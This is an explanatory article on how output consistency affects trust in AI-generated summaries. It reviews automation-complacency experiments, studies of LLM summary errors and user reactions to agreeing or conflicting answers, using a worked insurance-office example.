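# Output consistency and trust in AI-generated summaries

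## Trust, reliance and what consistency means

An AI summarizer is a program that shortens a document and is meant to keep its main content. Current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Most people who read an AI summary have skipped the original to save time, so they cannot judge the summary by comparing the two. They rely on other signs, including consistency, which means that the tool behaves as it did yesterday, its summaries look alike, and nothing in them seems out of place. Researchers have studied how such signs affect people's trust in machines since at least the 1980s, first with industrial controllers and autopilots and more recently with language models. However, a tool can be consistent in several ways at once and still be wrong, either in the same way every time or mostly on one kind of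 document.

Suppose an insurance office runs 1,000 documents through a summarizer in one month. Of these, 800 are short (letters, emails, forms) and 200 are long (surveyors' reports, medical files, policy contracts). A summary is faulty if it contains an error that could change what a reader does next. If 2% of the summaries of short documents and 30% of the summaries of long ones are faulty, the office has 16 faulty summaries of the first kind and 60 of the second, for an average error rate of 7.6%. A manager who had someone check a random sample would get a figure close to that average, and would probably report that the tool gets more than nine summaries in ten right. This is true of the month as a whole, but the average greatly overstates the error rate for short documents and greatly understates it for long ones.

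### Trust and reliance

The usual starting point for definitions is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to depend on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, a person's sense that a tool will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed if it fails. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a summary means accepting the text, acting on it or passing it on. Over-reliance is accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting outputs that are right.

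People's trust in a tool does not always match their reliance on it. A claims handler with forty minutes to read a ninety-page medical file may rely on a summary she distrusts, while a colleague who trusts the tool completely reads the whole file because the rules require it. Lee and See explain this with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, the effort of using the machine and people's confidence in their own ability all affect the later steps. In one study they review, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city, who had more confidence in their own knowledge, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Measuring both trust and reliance therefore takes separate data, such as a survey of how much staff trust a summarizer and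 a log of the summaries they accept.

Whether trust is appropriate depends on how well it fits the tool, and Lee and See describe that fit in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely trust matches actual reliability. Suppose the claims handler expects 92.4% of all summaries to be sound. Her calibration is perfect for the month's pile as a whole, but her expectation is 5.6 points too low for short documents, where 98% of summaries are sound, and 22.4 points too high for long documents, where 70% are sound. The two errors cancel because there are four times as many short documents as long ones.

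Resolution is how well trust distinguishes between levels of reliability. The summarizer is 28 points less reliable on a surveyor's report than on a letter. If the handler's confidence drops by only five points, her trust has low resolution. A tool's own confidence scores can have the same defect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe a code-reviewing program that attaches about 70% confidence to every review. If 70% of its reviews are right, the scores are well calibrated, but they don't help a programmer decide which reviews to believe.

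Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function, situation or moment rather than to the whole tool. Lee and See divide it into functional specificity, which concerns a machine's parts and modes, and temporal specificity, which covers both the passage of time and changes of situation, such as moving from a letter to a contract.

Lee and See advise particular attention to both resolution and specificity where performance depends heavily on context. When errors are uneven, clustering in certain documents, topics or parts of a text, specificity arguably has to come first. The handler cannot hold two levels of trust until she has sorted the documents into two groups, and varying her trust doesn't help if she sorts them by the wrong feature, such as how formal the summary sounds. Once she sorts by length, she can accept the summaries of short documents and read the long documents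 herself. The long documents are a fifth of the total but account for 60 of the 76 faults. With a single level of trust, she must either accept every summary, including those with the 60 faults, or doubt them all and also read the 800 short documents to find the other 16. If the error rate were 7.6% everywhere, there would be no groups to sort and good calibration would be enough.

Under the right conditions, people can trust some parts of an automated system more than others. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in other controllers that worked independently of it, and training about where decision aids are reliable helped air traffic controllers better match their trust to the aids' reliability. But an operator can see which controller has failed. Users of a summarizer probably find it harder to tell which kinds of document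 it handles badly, because it is a single system and its summary of a contract looks much like its summary of a letter.

### Five things called consistency

People call a summarizer consistent for at least five different reasons, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence of another.

| Sense of consistency | What stays the same | Can a reader see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run agreement | What repeated summaries of one document say | Only by running the tool again |
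| Freedom from contradiction | The account given within one summary | Yes, by reading it |
| Uniform style | Headings, length and tone | Yes, at a glance |
| Steady reliability | The error rate over time, whatever its level | No: someone must check samples month after month |
| Equal reliability across inputs | The error rate from one kind of document to another | No: someone must check samples of each kind |

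The office's summarizer could repeat itself word for word, never contradict itself, keep to one template and produce exactly 76 faulty summaries every month, and still get 30% of the long documents wrong. The monthly figure also stays steady only if the mix of documents does. If the long ones rose from 200 in 1,000 to 400, faulty summaries would rise from 76 to 132 without any change in the tool.

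Readers can learn little about a summary's errors from the summary alone. A contradiction proves that at least one statement is wrong, but a summary can be coherent and still misrepresent its source. Style gives no information about accuracy, yet it affects trust. Lee and See found that trust in websites often varied with surface features that had no obvious link to the system's capabilities, and that it tended to rise when a display presented concrete details in a consistent, clearly organised way. In one experiment, people trusted a system that always used a synthetic voice more than one that mixed synthetic and human speech. These findings concern websites and speech systems from around 2000, so the size of the effect for today's summaries is unknown, though some effect seems likely.

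Engineers measure something close to run-to-run agreement. Rabanser and colleagues ran AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases, five times on each task. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half the runs succeed. The measure is meant to be independent of accuracy, so a high score is little evidence that the work is right.

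Rabanser and colleagues give a good reason to value this kind of consistency. Suppose two agents are equally accurate, but one fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and the other fails on a different set each run. An organisation can put safeguards around the failures of the first agent only. The argument depends heavily on the failures being identifiable. In the insurance office, the failures cluster in long documents, which makes them manageable, but the handlers don't benefit until someone sorts the errors by length.

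### Why one document yields different summaries

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A different draw early in a summary changes the probabilities of later tokens, so two runs on the same document can quickly diverge. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which in theory removes chance. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, do not let users set the temperature.

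In practice, temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) asked one open model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

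The cause is how servers do arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A busy server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that the ordinary software did in 26.

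Queens is in New York City, so the first disagreement in this experiment was between two true statements. The repair made the model's output repeatable but no more accurate. If a model gives its highest probability to a misreading of a contract, the repaired software will produce that misreading in all 1,000 runs. Such an error is systematic, meaning that it recurs when the tool runs again on the same input, so comparing runs will not reveal it.

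There is some evidence that summarizers make lasting errors of this kind. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them, and gave several models the same texts more than once. The models' tendency to state conclusions too broadly did not change significantly from one test to the next, which shows a stable rate of error but not that each text went wrong in the same place each time. The odds of a broadened conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at temperature 0.7. Temperature can therefore affect accuracy, but establishing this requires checking summaries against their sources, because repeated outputs can repeat the same errors.

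### What goes wrong in a summary

Researchers divide summary errors in many ways. For financial texts alone, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten categories, among them swapped names, wrong numbers, lost negations and dropped hedges. Four broader kinds are enough for most purposes:

- **Fabrication** adds something the source does not contain. A letter gives no date for a leak, and the summary dates it to 3 March.
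- **Distortion** changes something the source does contain. In an example from *InFi-Check* (2026), a forecast that cinema takings should reach $9 billion becomes a statement that they did.
- **Omission** leaves out something important. A policy excludes flood damage, and the summary of its cover never mentions floods.
- **Overgeneralisation** states a conclusion more broadly than the source does. A drug that beat a placebo over 26 weeks in one group of young patients becomes "an effective and safe treatment option".

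*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of errors in summaries of conversations, uses the term "viewpoint distortion" for reporting a speaker's claim as fact. This error matters especially in an office that handles disputes. If a summary changes "The claimant says the lock was broken" to "the lock was broken", it presents the disputed point as settled.

Capable models may omit information more often than they fabricate it, although popular worry about AI centres on fabrication. When three models wrote long answers about research papers on microbes and cancer, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) counted between 64 and 68 omissions for each model and between 0 and 2 fabrications or distortions. Not all of these omissions are necessarily serious. The models' answers also contained between 51 and 62 points that the papers supported and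 the human experts had left out, so experts and models evidently select different points, and experts may also differ from each other. Even so, a missing exclusion is harder to catch than a fabricated date, because the summary contains no statement about it for the reader to check against the source.

Overgeneralisation is better documented. In tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, three of the newer models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while Claude models stayed close to the originals. For full-length medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries by expert writers. Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request. Peters and Chin-Yee applied a strict standard.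 They counted a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as broadening, and they did not check whether the broader claim was true.

Their models date from 2023 to early 2025, but newer systems also overstate what their sources show. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined research reports that seven current systems wrote from many sources. It used a language model to score how far each main claim went beyond the evidence in the cited documents. Across four sets of questions, the share of materially overstated claims ranged from 23% to 32% for OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, from 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Weighing many sources is harder than condensing one, so these rates do not apply to an office that summarizes one document at a time. They do suggest that buying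 a newer model will not by itself remove the problem.

### From predictability to faith

In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) described one way people might move from the signs they can see to trust in general. They proposed that trust between partners in a couple has three components, which develop in order. The first is predictability, which means one can anticipate what the partner will do because they have behaved consistently. Dependability follows as attention moves from particular acts to the partner's character. The third is faith, a feeling of security about how the partner will act in situations that have not yet come up.

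The theory has held up better than the evidence for it. It was based on a survey of established couples. Their answers fitted three distinct components, but such a survey cannot show which component came first. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, written forty years later, Rempel calls the study "seriously under-powered", treats its results as preliminary and says that there is still little research on how trust develops. In a later study that followed couples for two years, changes in trust depended less on how a partner had behaved in a conflict than on the motives people attributed to that behaviour.

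Trust in machines can also develop in the reverse order. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators read a description of an automatic system's purpose before using it. Faith mattered early on, then dependability, and predictability last. They conclude that trust does not pass through fixed stages but grows from whatever information is available, whether about what the machine does, how it works or why it was built. A new summarizer usually arrives with an announcement and a name that states its purpose, so staff may well start with something like faith, which the tidy, uniform summaries then seem to confirm.

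Predictability in this sense means that people can anticipate a system's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged operators' trust more than a large but constant one, and that trust can grow despite a systematic fault once operators have found a way to work around it. Operators can only work around a fault they know about. Suppose the claims handler spends her first week on fifty short letters. She should expect one faulty summary among them, and if faults are independent she has a 36% chance of meeting none (0.98⁵⁰). By the end of the week she has reason to call the tool predictable, and she is probably checking its summaries less closely than on the first day, since people tend to check a steadily reliable system less. If the next document is a ninety-page medical file, its summary has a 30% chance of being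 faulty.

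## What automation experiments found about steady performance and checking

People check a steadily reliable system less than one whose performance varies, and the best-known evidence for this comes from a flight simulation. Researchers call this habit complacency when a person monitors an automated system less than its reliability warrants and so misses its failures. Aviation investigators were using the word long before Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) first measured the effect in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*.

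### A steady machine and a busy operator

The 40 participants worked through four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. They did two tasks by hand, keeping a marker on target and managing the aircraft's fuel. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants had to spot the ones it missed. The routine caught 88% of malfunctions throughout for some participants and only a little over half throughout for others. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

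Participants noticed 33% of failures if their routine's reliability was constant and 82% if it alternated between two levels. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The constant routines were held at those same two levels, so the difference must come largely from steadiness rather than from how reliable the routine was.

When participants only had to monitor the automation, they detected its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability was constant, so the failures were easy enough to see. Constant reliability hurt detection only when participants had other work, as almost everyone who uses a summarizer does.

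People still monitored the automated task poorly when it was at the centre of the screen. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved it there in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* to test whether people had missed failures because the task sat at the edge of the display, away from the manual tasks. Bagheri and Jamieson reproduced the main effect in 2004, and in a companion study they found that people monitored better when told why the automation's reliability behaved as it did. May and colleagues (1993) found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

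In these studies the automation failed many times in a session. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested a system that failed only once in half an hour, which is closer to how a good summarizer performs. People with several tasks were more likely to miss that failure than people who only monitored the system, and more likely to miss it late in the session than early. The claims handler who should expect one fault in fifty summaries of letters is in a similar position, except that she reads them over a week.

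In their review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Why people stop looking

Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed one explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used the phrase "premature cognitive commitment" for a judgement that people form when they first encounter something and then keep without re-examining. An operator who sees the automation perform well for ten minutes decides that it is reliable, and nothing prompts her to reconsider until its performance visibly changes.

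A second explanation is that someone with three tasks cannot watch all of them at once, so she looks most often where her own actions matter most. Checking a gauge that an automatic routine already monitors seems a poor use of time, and increasingly so the longer the routine works well. This explains why the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, which a fixed first impression alone would not explain. Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid's wrong advice or to overlook something because the aid did not flag it. The two explanations are compatible, since a busy person could rely on a fixed first impression to decide what is safe to leave unchecked.

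The remedy could be to change people's impression or, if the problem is attention, to give them fewer competing tasks or a reason to return to the neglected one. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) handed the automated task back to the operator for part of the session. Monitoring improved afterwards, whether the hand-over followed a fixed plan or depended on how well the operator was performing. This result fits both explanations, because manual work draws the operator's attention back to the gauges and provides fresh experience of them.

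### How reliable does automation have to be?

Automation that people barely check can still be worth having if it makes few enough errors. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how reliable imperfect automation must be to help. They gathered 35 comparisons from 16 studies between people with an imperfect aid and people without one, and scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to help at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). This has since become a rule of thumb that people do better without an aid if its reliability is below about 70%.

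It is a rough rule. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how far performance with the aid differs from performance without it, in standard deviations. Their line was

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

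which crosses zero at 65%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect size, however, and the confidence interval for the crossing point ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies contained any case in which the aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group using similar tasks. Without those two studies there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

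In the insurance office, 70% of the summaries of long documents are sound, exactly the rule-of-thumb threshold. Rein and colleagues' line predicts a small benefit at that level (an effect size of about 0.34), but their interval is so wide that it would be unwise to keep or drop the tool based on that prediction.

Whether a tool meets the threshold also depends on what is counted. Rein and colleagues wanted the threshold for judging a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. The program passed comfortably if every pair of aircraft it rightly ignored counted as a success, and failed if none did. The same problem arises with summaries. Suppose each summary makes twenty statements and each faulty summary gets one wrong. If 30% of the summaries are faulty, only 1.5% of the statements are wrong, so the tool is 70% reliable when counted by summary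 and 98.5% reliable when counted by statement. A threshold means little until everyone agrees on the unit, and for a reader who acts on the whole summary, the sensible unit is the summary.

The kind of error also matters. An omission in a summary resembles a miss by an alerting system, and Wickens and Colcombe (2007) concluded in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that systems prone to misses appear to harm performance and that there is a case for accepting more false alarms to avoid them.

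### When predictable errors help

Steadiness can also make people and machines work better together, despite the apparent dangers described so far. In *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people defended cities from falling missiles in a computer game. A software agent aimed the gun, while the player fired it and could take over the aiming at any moment. Some agents' misses always went in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the target, while other agents' misses went in random directions. The researchers tuned each predictable agent and its unpredictable counterpart to hit about the same share of missiles when playing alone.

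| | No agent | Accurate agent, predictable errors | Accurate agent, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of missiles destroyed | 64% | 82% | 72% |
| Time the player spent aiming (seconds) | 25.1 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Player's trust (1 to 11) | – | 7.8 | 6.3 |

Players with the predictable agent destroyed more missiles, corrected the aim less, trusted the agent more and reported a lighter workload. Predictability helped much less when the agent was poor. With agents that could hit only about 30% of missiles on their own, players destroyed 60% if the errors were predictable and 58% if they were random, both slightly less than they destroyed without an agent. Trust was equally low whether the errors were predictable or random.

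The benefit depended on players being able to see the errors. The crosshair was on the screen, so after a few shots a player could learn that this agent aimed high and to the right, and adjust. Lee and See review an earlier experiment in which operators likewise learned to work around a constant fault. If a summarizer regularly made the same error, such as leaving the exclusions out of insurance policy summaries, a handler who knew about it could easily work around it by going straight to the exclusions in every policy. A handler who did not know would see only that the summaries read alike, which would give her a reason to stop checking.

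### Trust does not always follow performance

Complacency would correct itself if people trusted a tool less as its errors increased. Some experiments have tested whether they do by gradually changing an aid's reliability. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people which colour predominated in each of 300 images made of blue and orange squares. The task was hard because the proportions were 51 to 49. After each judgement, an automatic aid gave its own answer and the participant could change theirs. For one group the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct in six steps, and for the other it declined from 100% to 50%.

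Among the 80 participants in the analysis, trust barely changed in either group. Dependence, the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. The evidence is a difference between the two groups' trends, since neither trend was statistically significant on its own. Still, the result shows that a survey of trust could miss a change in people's behavior.

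Participants may have come to depend more on the improving aid without trusting it more because they had looked at every image themselves. They received no feedback, but as the aid improved, a disagreement became more likely to mean that the participant was wrong. People may well feel less sure of their wrong answers, so participants could have switched more often without noticing that the aid had changed. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, the adjustment came from their own view of the evidence, which a person who reads a summary instead of the document does not have.

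Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, ran a similar experiment in which participants learned the correct answer after every trial, but trust still did not follow the aid's reliability up or down. People whose aid started out reliable and got worse trusted it more throughout than people whose aid improved, even at the end, when it was right only half the time. Their accuracy also followed the aid's decline more closely than the other group's accuracy followed its improvement, which suggests that they relied on it more. Langer's account would predict such a lasting first impression. With a new summarizer, the first documents people use it on could therefore affect their trust for a long time.

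Errors on easy tasks can damage trust more than errors on hard ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) compared target-detection aids that failed on easy trials with aids that failed only on hard ones. People trusted the aids that failed on easy trials less and disagreed with them more often, even on the hard trials, where they most needed help. Their overall performance was also worse. People seem to treat an obvious error as evidence that the aid is generally incompetent. A summarizer that misspells the claimant's name may therefore lose more trust than one that leaves out a flood exclusion, although the exclusion matters far more to the claim.

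People also struggle to keep separate levels of trust for separate aids. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 participants watched two gauges while doing a tracking task, and each gauge had an automatic aid with a different reliability. The results suggested that people judged the aids together rather than one by one. This differs from the experiments in which operators lost trust only in the controller that had failed, and the competing tracking task may partly explain the difference. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, found something similar in a shape-sorting task. Reliability affected people's performance less when aids of different reliability were mixed at random than when each aid had its own session. An inbox of letters, forms and surveyors' reports is much more like the mixed condition, and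 it doesn't even have separate aids, because one program summarizes everything.

### Is complacency a real explanation?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticise complacency as a folk model, a familiar term that seems to explain behaviour but only renames it. For example, an investigator might conclude that a pilot missed a warning out of complacency, when the missed warning is the only evidence of complacency. This reasoning is circular, and no observation could show it to be wrong.

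Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that researchers define trust in automation and related concepts by things they can measure, such as detection rates and eye movements, and use them to make predictions that could fail. The 1993 experiment supports this reply, because it could have found that constant reliability made no difference, and it did find this in the condition where people only monitored. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is much stronger when people are called complacent after an accident, since nobody has measured how closely they were monitoring or what else they had to do. An office makes this mistake when it finds a faulty summary in a claim file and calls the handler complacent.

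Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) argued that missing a failure does not prove that someone monitored too little, because even a person who divides their attention perfectly between several tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To establish complacency, researchers must work out how often the person ought to check and show that they check less often than that. By this standard, the detection rates of 33% and 82% show that steady automation changes how well people monitor, but not which group was closer to the right amount of checking.

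The insurance office example shows what such a standard could look like. Suppose that reading a short document takes 3 minutes and a long one 30, that reading always reveals a fault, and that each missed fault creates 120 minutes of later work. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a fault multiplied by 120 exceeds the reading time. A short document has a 2% chance of a fault, so leaving it unread creates an expected 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 minutes of later work, less than the 3 minutes it takes to read. For a long document, the chance is 30% and the expected later work is 0.30 × 120 = 36 minutes, more than the 30 it takes to read. The best policy is therefore to read every long document and no short ones. A handler who follows it will let 16 faulty summaries through each month without being complacent.

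If she knows only the average error rate, the same calculation leads her to check the wrong documents. At 7.6%, the expected loss is about 9 minutes per document, so all 800 short documents would seem worth reading, at 3 minutes each, and none of the long ones, at 30. She would check 80% of the pile, which is hardly careless, but she would catch only the 16 faults in the short documents and miss the 60 in the long ones.

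People can move towards the right amount of checking if they learn how they are doing. In his dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined earlier studies and found that people verified an aid's advice more often when the aid performed worse. He then ran an experiment in which participants looked for threats in images using an alarm while also doing a tracking task. They received feedback after every trial, and their behaviour moved towards a calculated optimum. In related experiments, participants accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats to give more attention to tracking. This would look like complacency to anyone who counted only the missed threats. Schuler notes that the optimum still needs testing.

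### From gauges to summaries

None of these experiments involved reading summaries, so applying their findings to summaries is inference. The finding about competing work applies most readily, since complacency appeared when people had other tasks to do, which is also why people use summarizers. The effect of first impressions probably applies too, since users of a new tool often have only its early outputs to judge it by.

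Checking a summary takes much more work than checking the automation in the simulator. Participants in the simulator could glance at a gauge, which showed a malfunction whether or not the automated routine caught it. To check a summary, a claims handler has to open the medical file and read it, which is the work the summary was meant to save. If people stopped checking when it took a second, they will probably stop sooner when it takes half an hour.

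Feedback is also rare. A faulty summary may lead to a wrong payment that nobody questions, or to a complaint months later that nobody traces back to the summary. Schuler's participants learned the result of every trial, whereas the handler may go for weeks without finding out whether any summary was right. She therefore has little chance to learn from experience how much to check, and she may judge the tool mainly by how its summaries read.

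This probably removes the protection that variable reliability gave in 1993. The office's summarizer is highly variable, with 98% of its summaries sound for letters and 70% for surveyors' reports. That difference is roughly as large as the one that kept participants alert in the simulator, but they could notice the change because failures appeared on their screens. The handler sees the same headings and the same confident prose in both cases, so she is likely to treat the summarizer as equally reliable for both.

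In other respects the simulator may exaggerate the problem. Its participants had to watch continuously and react quickly, whereas a reader can think about a summary and come back to it later. The roughly 20 minutes before monitoring declined therefore have no obvious equivalent in an office. Some readers also know the subject well enough to notice when a summary is implausible.

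## How language model users respond to agreement, contradiction and a run of correct answers

People who cannot check a language model's answer may still notice whether it gives the same answer twice, whether the answer contradicts itself, and whether its earlier answers turned out to be right. Researchers have tested reactions to agreement and contradiction by randomly varying the texts people saw. In most of these experiments people responded strongly, even when the researchers had made agreement or contradiction unrelated to which answers were right. The evidence about a run of correct answers is weaker because it comes from people's reports of their own habits.

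Most of this research used models from 2023 and 2024 and asked people to answer factual questions in a single short session. The age of the models is the less serious limitation, because the researchers usually prepared the texts in advance and measured how people reacted to them. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, though, which would give readers fewer warnings. The task is a more serious limitation, because people often have a hunch about the answer to a factual question, whereas a claims handler has no view about a medical file until she reads it or its summary.

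### Several answers to one question

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of visible disagreement. The researchers asked 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, participants read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, each no longer than 180 words. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany, with similar supporting details. The researchers randomly assigned participants to 14 groups of 18, one for each possible sequence of right and wrong passages. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

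People rated the AI about 0.16 standard deviations lower when its passages conflicted. Most of those who commented on the conflict thought it showed that the AI did not understand the information, but others still found its reasoning sound.

Conflicting passages also made people less likely to switch from their first answer to the AI's. The counts below include only people whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of the passages they read. They leave out people who read two conflicting passages, because neither answer had a majority.

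| What participants read | First answer differed from the AI's | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 15 | 14 |
| Two or three passages that agreed | 42 | 40 |
| Three passages, two against one | 54 | 38 |

When people saw a single passage or passages that agreed, 54 of 57 (95%) switched answers, compared with 38 of 54 (70%) when the passages conflicted. Agreement between passages had almost no additional effect, because nearly everyone switched after seeing just one. Of the 19 people who began with the right answer and saw only wrong passages, 18 switched.

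These figures do not necessarily show that people gave up a correct belief. The final question was part of a comprehension test on the passages, so someone who still thought the United Kingdom was correct might have answered "Germany" because the text said so. The same doubt applies to the fall in switching from 95% to 70%. Someone merely reporting what she had read could give only one answer if every passage named the same country, but could choose between two if the passages conflicted, and one of those might be her own first answer. Switching could therefore fall without any change in how much people believed the AI. Some comments do suggest that people reconsidered. One participant said the differences forced them to stop and think, and another was encouraged that one of the two passages matched their own answer. Asking participants separately what they now believed would have shown whether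 they had changed their minds.

People who noticed a conflict did not always resolve it reliably. Some told Lee and colleagues that they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, while others said they chose the one that fitted what they already knew. People also did worse on the question about the main answer if the first passage they read was wrong.

Lee and colleagues also report that conflict improved comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations, but this finding is less secure than the effect on ratings. Average comprehension was about the same whether the passages agreed or conflicted, and the improvement appeared only in a statistical model that adjusted for the share of correct passages and other factors. The experiment had already balanced that share, since on average half the passages were correct in both consistent and conflicting sets. Adjustment also cannot fully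 separate conflict from the share of correct passages, because a set conflicts exactly when some of its passages are correct and others are wrong. In addition, the comprehension score rose with the share of correct passages, which suggests that people lost marks for accurately reporting a wrong passage and that the score does not measure comprehension alone.

### Why two passages helped more than three

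The reported gain in comprehension held for people who read two passages but disappeared for those who read three. Lee and colleagues then resampled their data to estimate how the effect would vary with model accuracy. Compared with one passage, two passages slightly improved comprehension at every accuracy from 50% to 98%, while three reduced it unless accuracy was close to 100%.

One explanation is that readers of three passages followed the majority. One participant was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". When two passages conflict, there is no majority, so a reader who wants an answer has to compare the passages or rely on what she already knows.

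Majority voting cannot be the whole explanation, however. If each passage is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three passages is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of cases. People who followed the majority should then have done better than people who read one passage. Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages were also too much to read carefully, so participants skimmed them, which is plausible but was not tested in the experiment. A summary is meant to save reading, so the burden of extra versions would probably matter at least as much in an office.

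The experiment tested the clearest kind of disagreement, in which the main answers conflict. In a preliminary study, Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses to 20 questions and found that the most common difference was in wording alone. In other pairs, the main answer was the same but the supporting details differed, or one response included more of them. Two summaries of a surveyor's report would probably differ in similar ways. If only one mentioned a crack in a supporting wall, a reader could easily miss the difference because the summaries wouldn't contradict each other.

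### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

People draw conclusions from agreement without being told to. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, ten GPT-4 responses to the same question at once. Each participant also saw a single response, and another set of ten with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. The display had no significant effect on their questionnaire answers about trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With so few participants, divided between four questions, the study could have detected only a large effect.

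In interviews, one participant who asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another thought that ten matching responses meant the model might be drawing on a reliable database. But variation also impressed one participant, who read differing accounts of who invented the lightbulb and called the system "really knowledgeable", whether or not all its facts were true. Someone who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle instead concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. How people interpret variation seems to depend partly on whether they think the question has one right answer. A reader might therefore take different details in two summaries as a sign of thoroughness, even when each summary has left out something important.

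The logic puzzle also shows how trusting the most common answer can mislead a reader. The task is to work out which of three people has an elder brother, and the correct answer is Clarissa. Of the ten responses that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family and so has no elder brother. How often agreement between runs indicates accuracy is a separate question.

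Some people look for agreement by asking the model again. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT and then retry them with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or a challenge to the first answer. In 44 of 47 cases, people submitted the same answer the second time. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. People corrected only three answers in the second round, so their confidence mostly rose without any gain in accuracy.

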